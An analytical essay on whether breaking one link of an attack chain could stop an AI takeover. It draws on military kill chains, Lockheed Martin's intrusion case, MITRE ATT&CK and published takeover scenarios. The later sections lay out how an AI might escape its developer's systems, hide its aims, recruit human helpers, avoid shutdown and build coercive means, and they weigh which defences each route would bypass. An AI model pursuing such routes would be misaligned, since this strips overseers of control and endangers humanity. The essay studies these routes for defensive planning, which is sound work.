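# Kill-chain reasoning and AI takeover: when breaking one link is enough

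## Attack chains, attack trees and layered defence: the basic ideas

Kill-chain reasoning is a way of thinking about attacks that take several steps. It is relevant to the fear that an AI system might one day take power from humans. If the system would have to complete many steps to do so, would stopping one of them be enough to prevent it?

An *AI takeover* is an event in which one or more AI systems gain power over humanity that humans did not grant and cannot take back. If governments voted to put an AI system in charge of their armies, that would not be a takeover, because humans would have granted the power. An AI system that seized a data centre for an afternoon, until engineers cut the electricity, would not have taken over either, because humans could take back what it had gained. A *stage*, or link, is one thing the attacker has to achieve on the way to the goal, by whatever means.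 For an AI system, one stage might be getting hold of computers that its developer does not control. It could complete that stage by renting the computers, stealing them or persuading somebody to lend them.

An AI system seems to need several steps to take over, because it starts with very little of what a takeover requires. It runs on computers that somebody else owns, pays for and can switch off, and it can act in the physical world only through machines and people it can direct. It would also have to overcome many governments, armies and companies, at least some of which would resist once they understood what was happening. A system with overwhelming superiority might do all of this at once, too fast for anyone to respond, in which case dividing the takeover into stages would have little practical use. A system that was merely very capable would have to keep running, gather the means to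 act, and reach a position in which human resistance no longer mattered, all before humans shut it down. Later steps would depend on earlier ones having worked, though which steps the system could skip is a harder question.

Soldiers, engineers and security specialists developed three tools for problems of this shape: the kill chain, the attack tree and defence in depth.

### The kill chain

A *kill chain* is a model of an attack as a sequence of stages, each of which must succeed before the next can begin. The US military developed the best-known version to describe its own attacks. In October 1996 General Ronald Fogleman, the Air Force Chief of Staff, predicted that early in the 21st century it would be possible to "find, fix or track, and target" anything that moved on the surface of the Earth. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000),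 the line became an unofficial slogan, which later gained "engage" and "assess". The magazine's *Compressing the Kill Chain* (2003) gave "kill chain" as the simpler name for the six-stage cycle.

The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* sets out what each step involves:

- Find: detect something that may be a target.
- Fix: confirm what it is and establish exactly where it is.
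- Track: keep it under continuous observation.
- Target: choose the effect and the weapon, and obtain approval to strike.
- Engage: carry out the strike.
- Assess: check whether the strike did what the commander wanted.

The process is called a chain because any one deficiency interrupts all of it, as Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011) explain in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*. American pilots had this problem in the 1991 Gulf War, when Iraqi crews fired mobile Scud missiles and drove away before the pilots could locate the launchers. The pilots had aircraft and bombs, but couldn't use them against launchers they had failed to find. Speed at one step also cannot make up for delay at another. Major General Daniel Leaf told Air & Space Forces Magazine that if an aircraft is 20 minutes away from its target, no data link will produce a strike in nine minutes.

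Each step an attacker must complete also gives the defender a chance to stop the attack. In *Dodging the Silver Bullet*, Major Robert Richardson, a reserve officer who flew large, slow transport aircraft, listed five things that anyone shooting at him had to do (find, decide, reach, hit and kill) and concluded that he would survive if he could prevent any one of them. Camouflage and jamming work against "find", the threat of retaliation works against "decide", and armour works against "kill". An article from NDU Press (2014) likewise argues that countries that want to keep US forces at a distance would only need to disrupt either the "find" or the "strike" part of the American kill chain.

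Other planners designed their chains from the start to describe an enemy's actions. Hutchins and colleagues mention one for roadside bombs, which begins with the bombers' funding and ends with the explosion. They developed their own seven-phase chain for intrusions into computer networks.

The military sequence is less rigid than the chain metaphor suggests, though. The U.S. Air Force publication allows crews to carry out some steps in parallel, and if they lose track of a target, they go back to "fix" or even "find". "Assess" exists partly so that commanders can decide whether to attack again. Richardson, too, expects an attacker who hits without killing to start another cycle. Breaking a link stops the current attempt, but the attacker may try again.

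### Attack trees, AND and OR

A chain has one path through it, whereas most attackers can reach their goal in more than one way. An *attack tree* is a diagram that makes room for this. It breaks the attacker's goal into subgoals and joins them by AND, where the attacker needs all of them, or by OR, where any one is enough. Mauw and Oostdijk, in *Foundations of Attack Trees*, use the example of a diner who wants a free lunch, and part of their tree fits into two lines:

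- To eat and run: order a meal AND leave without paying.
- To leave without paying: run out of the door OR climb out of the bathroom window.

A *route* is one complete combination of steps that reaches the attacker's goal. There are two here: order and run, or order and climb. A restaurant that bars its bathroom window has blocked one route, and the diner will use the door. A restaurant that takes payment before it serves the food has blocked both, since nobody can then eat and leave without paying. (It has done nothing about the diner who talks another customer into picking up the bill, which is elsewhere in the full tree. Mauw and Oostdijk count six routes in all.)

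Schneier (1999), in *Attack Trees*, the article that made the method popular, gives the general rule that a goal with AND beneath it is possible only if every part is possible, while a goal with OR beneath it is possible if any alternative is. To block an OR goal, the defender therefore has to make every alternative impossible. In his example, a burglar could open a safe by picking the lock, learning the combination, cutting the safe open, or arranging in advance for somebody to install it badly. Some of these methods have several steps. To overhear the combination, for instance, the burglar has to listen in on a conversation AND get the owner to say the numbers during it. Schneier marks each of the lowest-level steps as possible or impossible, using values he made up for illustration, and works upwards. Two complete attacks remain possible, cutting the safe open and bribing the owner, and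 a better lock would prevent neither.

Attack trees descend from *fault trees*, in which an engineer starts with an unwanted event and works down to the combinations of failures that could cause it. A Boeing document on the use of fault trees in aircraft design credits Bell Telephone Laboratories with the idea in 1962 and Boeing with applying it to the Minuteman nuclear missile. Ericson (1999) names H. Watson and A. Mearns as the developers and dates their work to about 1961. *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (2013), a survey, traces the move into security to Weiss in 1991 and Amoroso in 1994. According to *Graph models for Cybersecurity* (2023), hardly anyone noticed Weiss's version until Schneier published his.

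Specialists disagree about whether fault trees and attack trees are really the same thing. The diagrams look alike, but the alternatives under an OR are accidental failures in a fault tree and an attacker's choices in an attack tree. An engineer can often neglect a very improbable failure, but an attacker may choose an alternative precisely because the defender neglected it.

### Defence in depth

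Chains and trees both describe the attacker's problem. In *defence in depth*, the defender uses several protective measures, called *layers*, so that the failure of some of them does not compromise safety.

The idea comes from fortification. Concentric castles had a higher inner wall behind the outer one, so attackers who got over the outer wall faced a second set of defenders above them. Designers of nuclear power stations applied the same principle to radioactive material, which, unlike an attacker, has no intentions. They seal the fuel inside metal tubes, put the tubes inside a steel pressure vessel, and put the vessel inside a containment building, so radioactive material has to escape all three to reach the public. In computer security, the phrase came to mean a succession of tools. The CyberWire's *kill chain models* describes the approach that prevailed before the work of Hutchins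 and his colleagues at Lockheed Martin, in which a second tool would take over if the first failed, then a third if the second failed, and so on.

The usual illustration is the Swiss cheese model of James Reason, a British psychologist who studied how accidents happen in hospitals, aircraft and industrial plants. Each layer is a slice of cheese, and its weaknesses are the holes. The holes open, close and move as people make mistakes, equipment wears out and managers change the rules. Most hazards pass through a hole in one slice and meet solid cheese in the next. An accident happens when holes in all the slices line up for a moment and a hazard passes through.

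The picture explains why a defender might be content with several mediocre measures instead of searching for a perfect one. But it depends heavily on the holes being in different places, and a single shared cause can open a hole in every slice at once. Reason was also thinking mainly of accidents, in which a hazard drifts into a gap by bad luck. An intelligent attacker looks for gaps and can wait until they line up.

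A stage is something the attacker needs to achieve, and a layer is a defence put in the attacker's way. The two are easy to confuse because an attacker may have to get past several of either. Richardson's "reach" is a single stage, and he mentions that the Soviet Union defended itself at this stage with three layers: radar, missiles and interceptor aircraft. Similarly, if an AI system needs computers outside its developer's control, the developer might limit the system's network connections, run software that looks for unusual traffic, and have staff check large purchases of computing. The system still has only one stage to complete, and if it finds a way that involves none of these three layers, such as a sympathetic outsider offering the computers, they won't stop it. One layer may also cover several stages. A night watchman who walks the whole building may catch a burglar at the door,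 at the safe or on the way out.

Ten layers of defence around one stage may make that stage very hard to complete, but they do not count as ten separate occasions on which the attacker's plan can fail.

### Two sayings about attackers and defenders

People who argue about security often rely on one of two sayings. One is that the attacker needs to succeed only once, while the defender has to succeed every time. The other is that the defender needs to catch the attacker only once, while the attacker has to get everything right.

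Bejtlich (2009) contrasts two dilemmas in a short post on a network-security blog, *Defender's Dilemma vs Intruder's Dilemma*. The Defender's Dilemma is that an intruder has to exploit only one of an organisation's computers to compromise the whole organisation. The Intruder's Dilemma is that the defender has to detect only one sign of the intruder's presence to begin a response, though this does not by itself end the attack.

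The saying that favours the attacker has a parallel outside computing. In 1984 the Irish Republican Army bombed a hotel in Brighton during the Conservative Party's conference, killing five people but not its main target, the prime minister Margaret Thatcher. The Irish Examiner's *Thatcher saved by signing one last document* reports that the group's statement afterwards included the words "we only have to be lucky once. You will have to be lucky always." Here the alternatives joined by OR are successive attempts over time, any one of which may succeed.

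The sayings sound like opposite verdicts on who has the advantage, and people quote them against each other as though one had to be wrong. In fact they describe different structures:

| How the attacker's steps combine | What the attacker needs | What the defender needs |
|---|---|---|
| OR: any one of several alternatives will do | One alternative that works | To block all of them |
| AND: every one of several steps is necessary | All of the steps to work | To block one of them |

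Most real systems contain both. Suppose a thief wants to steal a painting from a museum. He has to get into the building AND take the painting off the wall AND carry it away. He can get in through the front door OR the skylight OR the loading bay. He needs only one of these entrances, so two excellent locks are no help if the third is broken. But the guards need to stop him at only one of the three steps, because the burglary requires all of them. If he can't get the painting off the wall, he leaves without it, whichever entrance he used.

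Both claims can be true, but each depends on a condition. The remark about locks assumes that the thief can find the broken one. The remark about guards assumes that catching him means stopping him, but an alarm that rings in an empty office detects the thief without preventing the theft. And if he gets away empty-handed and can come back next week, that evening's attempt, with all its ANDs, is only one branch of a larger OR, because he needs only one attempt to succeed.

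## The argument that one broken link stops the attack

Eric Hutchins, Michael Cloppert and Rohan Amin developed their kill chain at Lockheed Martin, an American defence company, as a way of dealing with spies. Patient and well-funded groups were breaking into companies and government agencies, sometimes over several years, to steal information such as rocket designs. Most organisations relied on patching known software flaws and on cleaning up after a break-in. Hutchins and colleagues thought this was inadequate. Nobody can patch a flaw before knowing about it, and an organisation that starts to respond after the break-in has already missed every earlier chance to prevent it. They proposed to study each intrusion from the intruder's side, and divided it into seven phases:

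- Reconnaissance: choose a target and learn about it, for instance by collecting names and email addresses from conference websites.
- Weaponisation: hide a malicious program inside an ordinary-looking file, such as a PDF.
- Delivery: get the file to the target.
- Exploitation: set off the hidden code, usually by means of a software flaw, though tricking a person into running it also works.
- Installation: put a *backdoor* on the computer, meaning a program that lets the intruder keep coming back.
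- Command and control: have the backdoor contact a server that the intruder runs, so that the intruder can give it instructions.
- Actions on objectives: do whatever the intrusion was for, which usually means copying data and sending it out.

Intruders achieve their goal only in the last of seven phases, and they have to complete the other six to reach it. Hutchins and colleagues infer that "just one mitigation breaks the chain and thwarts the adversary". They use "mitigation" to mean a measure that stops a phase rather than just detecting it.

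Hutchins and colleagues also conclude that, contrary to conventional wisdom, these aggressors have "no inherent advantage over defenders". The seven phases alone don't establish this, because an intruder who fails today may succeed next month. They reason that building new tools and renting new servers for every attempt would cost too much, so persistent intruders have to reuse some old ones, and a defender who has seen those before can look for them. They call any such recognisable trace an *indicator*, which might be a single network address or a whole pattern of behaviour. But they say defenders keep the upper hand on the condition that they introduce countermeasures faster than the intruders change their methods, so the advantage depends on which side adapts faster.

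### Three emails in March 2009

Their evidence is a case from their own company, Lockheed Martin. On 3 March 2009 its incident response team found a suspicious attachment on an email to five people, all of whom had received similar malicious emails before. The sender posed as a real employee of the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics. The attachment displayed a genuine form from the institute's website and contained a hidden backdoor. It exploited a flaw in Adobe's PDF software that Adobe had documented on 19 February but did not patch until 10 March.

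A second email arrived the next day, this time about a missile defence conference. The team blocked it because it had enough in common with the first, and the analysts added its new features to their records.

The third email, on 23 March, looked quite different. It contained a PowerPoint file of celebrities without make-up, and it exploited a flaw that neither Microsoft nor Lockheed Martin knew about. Microsoft acknowledged the flaw ten days later and issued a patch on 12 May, fifty days after the email arrived. A defender who was relying on patches, or on recognising the exploit, would have had no protection during that time. But the intruder had not changed everything:

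| | 3 March | 4 March | 23 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bait | Aeronautics committee form | Missile defence conference | Celebrities without make-up |
| Sender's email address | First | Same | New |
| Network address the sender used | First | New | Same as on 4 March |
| Software flaw | Known PDF flaw | Same | Unknown PowerPoint flaw |
| Method of packing the hidden program | First | Same | Same, with a new key |
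| Installer and backdoor | First | Same | Same |
| Control server | First | Same | Same |

The team stopped the third attempt at the delivery stage, before the new exploit could run. Hutchins and colleagues do not specify which repeated feature gave the email away. It was most likely the network address, the only part of the delivery that the intruder had used before, but the team could also have detected the reused packing method in the attachment. If the email had got through, the team would have had two more chances to catch the attack, because it reused the old backdoor and the old control server.

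The case is only one campaign, and the defenders picked it to illustrate their own method. They also could not have included an intrusion they had failed to notice. The case is good evidence that the method can work against a capable intruder with an unknown exploit, but it doesn't show how often the method works.

### Learning from repetition

The March case supports the slogan less than it first seems to. The team broke one link each time and the intruder got nothing, but on 23 March they could break the link only because of what they had learned from the two earlier emails. If they had deleted those emails without studying them, they would have had little reason to suspect the third. The case also doesn't show that they would have stopped the same PowerPoint file from a stranger who had built every part of the attack from scratch.

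The case therefore supports the narrower claim that repetition gives the defender information, which can make up for a weakness elsewhere in the chain. How long the information stays useful depends on how easily the intruder can change the feature the defender has identified. Cloppert's article *Security Intelligence*, written for the security training organisation SANS, compares two such features. An intruder can easily change a forged sender's address. Finding another badly configured mail server that nobody else is using takes more effort, so identifying the server helps the defender for longer.

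Hutchins and colleagues recommend using many defenses rather than relying on one barrier. Their grid lists the seven phases down the side and six things a defender might do along the top: detect, deny, disrupt, degrade, deceive and destroy. They want defenders to fill in as much of the grid as they can, and they equate completeness with resilience. Analysts who catch an intruder late in the chain should work backwards to find out how he completed the earlier phases, and those who catch him early should still work out what would have happened next. The aim is to force him to change every phase of his attack before he can succeed.

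"Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense" gives a made-up example in which an intruder makes three attempts over seven months. In December the defenders block the delivery and find a previously unknown exploit inside. In March the intruder repackages the same exploit, delivers it a different way, and gets past the measures that worked in December. The defenders still stop him because they have a measure further along the chain. If they had assumed that one broken link was enough and relied only on their December measure, the second attempt would have succeeded. The paper also concedes that in the real case it describes, if the team had concentrated on what happens after a break-in, the intruder could have beaten them simply by using a different backdoor and installer.

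Lockheed Martin later dropped much of this caution. In 2011 it had claimed only that the aggressor has no inherent advantage. In its 2015 guide to the method, *Gaining the Advantage*, it claimed that "stopping adversaries at any stage breaks the chain of attack!" and that the odds therefore favour the defender. Ee, O'Brien and colleagues (2023), who have reservations about the whole approach, quote the line in a footnote to *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*.

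### Detecting an intruder is not stopping one

The intruder's dilemma sounds like the Lockheed Martin claim by Hutchins and colleagues that one measure stops the intruder, but Bejtlich was writing about one sign that starts a response. He wrote that the defender "only needs to detect one of the indicators of the intruder's presence" and can then "initiate incident response".

Bejtlich qualifies the advantage that the dilemma gives the defender. Whether anyone sees the sign depends on how much of the network the security team can observe, and the team often has little say in this because other departments own the computers. He adds that discovery becomes more likely as the intruder spreads to more machines. This helps the defender only if he can safely let the incident grow.

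A sign also needs interpretation. In *Incident Detection Paradigms*, posted the following month, Bejtlich describes an alert as the beginning of an analysis. Somebody has to check it against network traffic, system logs and other evidence before it becomes a warning that justifies a response. He rejects the view that the best intruders are undetectable, because hardly anyone can hide perfectly forever. He concedes that intruders who stay briefly and take little are harder to find, but he regards a short stay and a small theft as good for the defence.

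The argument that one broken link stops the attack is reasonable when the intruder is a spy who needs months to learn anything useful, but it would be wrong about an attacker who could do permanent damage in an hour. After the first sign of an attack, someone has to notice it, believe it, decide what to do and do it successfully, and the attacker can keep working in the meantime.

### Five premises

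Hutchins and colleagues, like Bejtlich, take for granted several things that an argument about a different attacker would have to establish. Breaking one link is enough to stop an attack if five premises hold:

1. Every route to the attacker's goal passes through the link.
2. The barrier at the link holds against this attacker.
3. A blocked attacker cannot simply try again.
4. Someone notices the attempt and acts.
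5. The break comes before irreversible harm.

A defender doesn't need to detect failed attacks if a barrier blocks every route and will hold forever. But few barriers are that good. If the attacker can return with a better method, the defender has to notice the failed attempt and either improve the barrier before the next one or disable the attacker.

The Lockheed Martin team broke the attack at the delivery link, but did not cover every route an attacker could take. Anyone who wants to plant a malicious program has to deliver it somehow, and the team's measures dealt only with a particular intruder's email. That covered the route this intruder took, since all three attempts in March came by email. According to Hutchins and colleagues, however, intruders of this kind also frequently used websites and USB sticks between 2004 and 2010. An employee with legitimate access to the files would not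 have needed to deliver anything.

A defender can easily satisfy this premise on paper by describing the stage broadly. A broader description makes it more certain that the attacker must complete the stage, but less likely that any one measure will prevent him. For example, every burglar has to get into the house, but no single lock can keep every burglar out, because a lock on the front door blocks only some of the routes in.

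The barrier held against this attacker all three times, partly because he reused his tools. According to the Lockheed Martin paper, he did so because new ones are expensive, but a different attacker might find them cheap. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) argue that the main danger of advanced AI in cyberattacks is that it could sharply reduce the time, money or rare skill that some stages require. An expert may need months to find an unknown software flaw, which has kept many attackers from trying. If AI made such work easy enough, a barrier that had stopped nearly every attacker might no longer stop any. Rodriguez and colleagues do not discuss how this would affect the Lockheed Martin argument, but it would probably weaken it, because an attacker who could easily produce a new backdoor, packing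 method and server for every attempt would leave the defender much less repetition to learn from.

The team's response on 3 March left the intruder able to send more emails, and he tried again within a day, then once more nineteen days later. The defence survived because the team noticed each attempt, analysed it and prepared for the next one. An antivirus program that silently deleted the first email would have protected its five recipients equally well that day, but nobody would have recorded the packing method or the backdoor.

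The break also came early enough, before the intruder had started looking for data. This matters in espionage because the victim can't make a spy forget what he has read. Hutchins and colleagues add that cleaning up afterwards would not have undone the damage on an infected laptop that somebody had already taken outside the protected network. In an AI takeover the final loss is irreversible by definition, so a defender who relies on one link must break it while humans can still recover from whatever the system has already done.

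So the intruder in March was free to return, and he had routes that the team's barrier did not cover. The team won because he kept choosing email and because they learned faster than he changed his methods, and the seven-phase structure of an intrusion does not guarantee either of these.

### The dispute between the kill chain and ATT&CK

The main criticism of the kill chain is that real attackers skip stages, change their order and repeat them. For this reason its best-known rival, MITRE ATT&CK, is a public catalogue of what intruders have been known to do rather than a sequence. It lists *tactics*, which are the intruder's short-term goals, such as stealing passwords, and the *techniques* for achieving each one. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, explains on its *Frequently Asked Questions* page that the tactics are "unordered and may not all occur in a single intrusion",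 because intruders' goals change as an operation goes on.

The catalogue's origins help to explain the difference. *MITRE ATT&CK* (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018) describes exercises on part of MITRE's own network, in which some staff imitated known intruders while others tried to detect them. The exercises began from the assumption that the intruder was already inside. A kill chain is of little use to a defender who assumes this, because the most attractive links to break come before the break-in.

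Cloppert had already accepted part of the criticism. The version of the chain he described for SANS is not a linear flow. Some phases may happen in parallel, and the earlier ones can change places. He lists weaponisation after reconnaissance only for convenience. He is interested in how far the intruder has got, because the defender can use this to judge how much damage to expect and what to investigate.

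Critics point out that attackers reorder, repeat and skip stages, but these habits do not weaken the argument about one link equally. Reordering hardly weakens it. A burglar who needs both a key and a van is stuck without the key, whichever he tries to get first. Repeating a stage gives the attacker more attempts at it, but also gives the defender more chances to see him. Skipping a stage is far more serious, because a stage that the attacker can skip does not lie on every route. The catalogue by Strom and colleagues includes the use of valid accounts, in which the intruder logs in as somebody else. An intruder who already has the password may not need to exploit any software flaw, and patching every machine in the building will not keep him out.

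The number of links is also partly a matter of choice. Cloppert's version for SANS has six phases and the Lockheed Martin paper has seven. ATT&CK went public in 2015 with nine tactics and had fifteen by April 2026. Strom and colleagues explain that MITRE added one of the new tactics by splitting a single goal, collecting data and sending it out, into two, because the two steps can happen at different times and a defender can detect them in different places. The change was sensible, but it did not make any intruder's job harder. An analyst therefore cannot work out how many chances the defender has by counting the links in a model.

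Strom and colleagues' second complaint is that kill chains are too general to connect with particular defences. They say a kill chain is useful for understanding an intruder's overall goals, but not for showing how one action relates to another or which measure would reveal it. They illustrate the detail needed with an intruder who wants to know how a network is set up. He can find out with one standard Windows command, and a defender might decide to record every use of it, but the intruder can get the same information with a different command. Strom and colleagues warn that it is unrealistic to expect to cover every technique in the catalogue, let alone every way of carrying one out.

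Ee and colleagues, who wrote for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group, brought the dispute into the discussion of *frontier AI*, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. They choose ATT&CK over the kill chain as a model for managing the risks. They consider the chain an idealised description that attackers do not always follow, and find it hard to connect with concrete defensive measures. Given how varied the risks from frontier AI are, they think it could be too simplistic to capture important information. They also observe that many attacks on AI models at the time needed very little preparation. Someone with ordinary public access could type in a carefully worded input, and that was the whole attack. A defender who hopes to break an early link has no early link to break in such a case. (Ee and colleagues were unsure whether this would last, and expected that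 later attacks might be much more complex.)

These were attacks on AI systems, and an AI system trying to take power would presumably have more to do. But the objection about skipped stages applies at least as strongly to such a system as to a human intruder. Lockheed Martin's phases summarise several years of activity by a certain kind of spy. Nobody has a comparable record of AI takeovers, so a list of takeover stages is a guess about which steps a very capable system could not skip.

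Supporters of the kill chain reply that it is still useful for finding gaps. Rodriguez and colleagues use the chain for the stages of an attack and ATT&CK for the detail within each stage. They picked out seven typical kinds of attack from records of real incidents, including more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks. They then looked for the stages that attackers find hardest, because those are good places for defenders to disrupt an attack. They compared these stages with the tests that developers were running on AI models and found that the tests paid a lot of attention to exploiting software flaws but often neglected reconnaissance, avoiding detection and keeping access after a break-in. The model they tested, Gemini 2.0 Flash, is long out of date and its scores no longer matter much, but the finding about neglected stages does not depend on them.

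The chain is still widely used for this kind of work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adapts the version by Rodriguez and colleagues to show where AI systems can now help an attacker. MITRE calls its ATT&CK framework and the kill chain complementary, and in an undated paper on threat-based defence it recommends Lockheed Martin's chain to organisations that have been relying on patches and lists of blocked addresses.

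This reply is convincing, but it supports a more modest use of the chain. Listing the probable stages of an attack can reveal that nobody is guarding one of them, which is useful to know even if the list is incomplete and some attackers would skip stages. This use requires none of the five premises, but a defender needs them to conclude that one stage is so well guarded that he can leave the others alone.

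## The stages of an AI takeover and whether any is indispensable

Breaking one link is enough to prevent an AI takeover only if every route to a takeover passes through that link. There are no recorded takeovers to test this against, but several writers have described how one might happen. If even one plausible description lacks a given stage, a takeover could bypass a defender who guards only that stage.

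### How writers imagine a takeover

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a system far more intelligent than any human. Holden Karnofsky's 2022 Cold Takes essay, *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, lists what such a system could do: design better AI, break into software across the world, manipulate people, make a fortune and invent weapons that overpower armies. It would also plan well enough to avoid any attempt that humans might detect and stop. There is no point looking for a weak stage in this account, because that last ability rules one out by assumption.

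Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy and later joined the AI company Anthropic, thinks that much weaker systems could win too. He supposes that AI systems with roughly human abilities coordinate against humanity, leaving aside why they would. Their advantage would be their numbers. He assumes that training the first such system takes about 10^30 calculations and that running one copy takes about 10^14 per second. The computing used for training could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year, equal to about 6% of the world's working-age population, even before the copies earned any money to rent more computers.

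Karnofsky describes two ways an AI takeover could go. In one, humans have already put AI systems to work throughout the economy. The systems behave well and wait, but most of their servers are in a few places, which humans could shut down if the plan became obvious. So they need what he calls an "AI headquarters", somewhere they can run servers and factories without the risk of being switched off. Human allies might rent it for them, a government might agree to protect it, or the systems might fool a company into thinking its servers were busy with its own work. In the other version, humans have been cautious and have allowed very few human-level systems. One of them breaks into enough servers to run a few copies of itself, recruits a few people and makes money, until those people are running a huge number of AIs on its behalf. To an outsider, these people might look like traders who rent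 a lot of servers.

AI 2027, a scenario from 2025, follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain. In the ending where the company keeps racing against China, its AI never has to escape. The US government deploys it throughout the military and among policymakers because it does very well on tests and China is close behind. The AI encourages this, though it has little persuading to do. It then helps the country build robots rapidly, and once there are enough, it releases a biological weapon that kills everyone.

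*Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) gives two more accounts, written to work out how outsiders might detect an AI system that nobody controls. In the first, an AI agent inside a developer's research systems realises that the developer may soon modify it or shut it down. Over several weeks it quietly obtains extra computing power and copies itself elsewhere. By the time researchers try to isolate it, the other copies are running and can fund themselves. In the second, a defence ministry puts an AI system in charge of military supplies. Over six months its decisions drift away from what the commanders want, while its explanations satisfy its supervisors. The ministry discovers the problem in the middle of a war, when troops at the front run short and nobody can quickly undo the arrangements the system has made.

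Bollinger and colleagues judged in June 2026 that the escape needed abilities AI systems had not fully demonstrated, though the gap was narrowing fast. They judged that the ministry case needed no new abilities. Both stories describe how an AI could get into a position from which a takeover might follow, though neither ends in one. The ministry could still remove its system if it accepted the disruption.

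| Stage | Karnofsky: many AIs | Karnofsky: few AIs | OpenBrain: race ending | Escaped agent | Ministry system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running beyond human control | Needed | Needed | Not needed until the end | Needed | Not needed |
| Concealment | Needed until the AIs can defend themselves | Needed | Needed for its aims only | Needed at first | Needed for the extent of its decisions |
| Getting money and computing power | Humans supply much of it | Needed | Humans supply it | Needed | Humans supply it |
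| Human helpers | One option among several | A few recruits | People who don't know its aims | Not specified | Staff doing their jobs |
| A means of coercion | Weapons, or control of other people's equipment | Not specified | Robots and a biological weapon | Not specified | None |
| Surviving the human response | Needed | Needed | Needed | Needed | Removing it becomes costly |

The stage in the last row comes closest to appearing in every account, because by definition an AI system that humans can still remove has not taken over. This makes the stage indispensable, but it doesn't help a defender decide what to do, since "stop the AI from gaining power we can't take back" only restates the problem.

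Only some takeover stories require the AI to copy itself out of the developer's systems. A developer who made this impossible would stop the escaped agent, but would not change the race ending of AI 2027.

Agreement across all the columns can't establish that a stage is indispensable, because these writers have read one another and a very capable system might find a route that none of them thought of. But one convincing exception is enough to show that a stage is dispensable.

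### Escaping and staying inside

An AI system that escapes has to find new computers, money to pay for them and a way to deal with the outside world. It may leave traces each time it acquires something. Nobody depends on it, so authorities who find a copy have little reason to leave it running.

An AI system that stays on its owner's systems gets all of this from the owner, along with legal permission to use it. Staff who rely on it will also object to losing it. But the people who control those systems can switch it off, so it has to make sure that none of them wants to.

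The two cases call for different defences. To stop an escape, a developer can guard the model's *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained AI system, and watch for unexplained use of computers. These measures don't hinder a system whose owner is happy with it. In that case, the owner needs to limit what they hand over to the system and keep people who can still do the work if it has to be removed.

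In the full version of AI 2027, officials plan for what to do if an AI turns against them and agree on an emergency shutdown system for data centres. The intelligence agencies worry mainly that an AI might escape and ally itself with a foreign adversary. In the race ending, the AI doesn't need a foreign ally because the US government protects it, and a shutdown system doesn't help if the government doesn't want to use it.

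### Concealment

Concealment looks like a good candidate for a choke point, a step on every route to takeover. While an AI system is still weak, humans who understood what it was doing would switch it off, so it has to keep them from understanding. Some form of concealment appears in all five accounts.

But what the system has to hide varies a great deal. The escaped agent has to hide copies of itself, which somebody could find. A system that stays inside may only have to hide its aims. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, a podcast interview from July 2025, Karnofsky suggested that an AI's best strategy might be to do nothing but be honest and helpful while people put it in charge of more and more, until it was too late to stop it. He thought that researchers might find hints of deception by examining the model's internal workings, but were unlikely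 to find convincing evidence if the AI never misbehaved.

Concealment can also fail without stopping the takeover, for example if it fails late. Karnofsky's Cold Takes essay points out that countries hesitate to attack even fairly small states that could do serious damage in return. An AI headquarters might gain the ability to do such damage while its intentions were still ambiguous, and exposure would matter much less after that.

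The other way is for humans to discover the deception and carry on. In AI 2027, OpenBrain's researchers find that their AI has been lying about the results of research that could have exposed it. The news leaks, causing a public outcry, and the company must decide whether to go back to a less capable model. The evidence is frightening but speculative, China is only a few months behind, and the people making the decision would lose power if they slowed down. The scenario has two endings, one for each decision, and both follow the same discovery.

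This is fiction, so it isn't evidence of how often a company would ignore such a warning. An AI probably needs concealment in the early stages of a takeover, but a defender who exposes it gains only a warning.

### Human cooperation

In nearly all of the accounts, people help the AI, knowingly or not. An AI system has no body, and people own the land, guard the buildings and repair the machines. In Karnofsky's account, human allies are especially useful as a front. If the AI's headquarters officially belongs to a person, the authorities may find it hard to recognise the danger.

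Whether this stage is indispensable depends on what counts as cooperation. If it includes help from people who don't know the AI's aims, such as the engineers in AI 2027 who build robots as part of their jobs, it may well be necessary, but nobody could prevent it. If only deliberate accomplices count, defenders can try to prevent cooperation through warnings, criminal penalties and rewards for informants, but the AI may be able to manage without accomplices.

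A cybersecurity researcher whom Bollinger and colleagues interviewed said that human attackers usually rely on other people, for instance by buying stolen passwords or sharing infrastructure, whereas an AI system could carry out a whole cyberattack by itself. Karnofsky observes that customers can usually rent servers without appearing in person, and that an AI could sign the agreement digitally and send the payment. This shows that an AI could get started without accomplices, but not that it could seize an army without them.

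The AI may also need only a few accomplices, and it can approach a great many people. If it approached a million and 99.9% of them refused, it would still have a thousand helpers. Some of those who refused would presumably report it, though, so recruiting is risky for an AI that still needs to stay hidden.

The cooperation of other AI systems may be harder to get. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Karnofsky guessed that many of the obstacles to a takeover would come from coordination between AIs at different companies. Responsible companies might also use their own systems to detect and counter rogue ones. Such obstacles matter more if several companies are close together in the race. In AI 2027, one company, OpenBrain, dominates the American race. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) starts from the observation that several companies now seem to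 be competing for the lead, and gives OpenBrain two rivals only a month behind.

Rival AIs could still make a deal with each other. In the ending of AI 2027 where OpenBrain slows down, the Americans secure the cooperation of a hostile Chinese AI by promising it resources in deep space. An AI that can accept such an offer from humans could also accept one from another AI. Karnofsky also thinks humans would be in great trouble if nearly all AI systems were trying to take over, even for different reasons. Disagreement among AIs protects humans only if some of them side with humans.

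### Control of physical machinery

Computers need electricity and cooling, and their parts wear out. An AI system that killed or lost the people who maintain its computers would not last long unless machines could do the same work. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* makes this a condition of the attack, saying that a hostile AI could move against humans as early as 2030, once it has automated enough of the economy to survive without them. In AI 2027 itself, the AI has robots before it uses a biological weapon.

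Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, argue that a robotic weapon that humans no longer control still depends on them for fuel, ammunition and maintenance, so it can do only so much damage before its supplies run out. They compare losing control of a single such weapon to an industrial accident.

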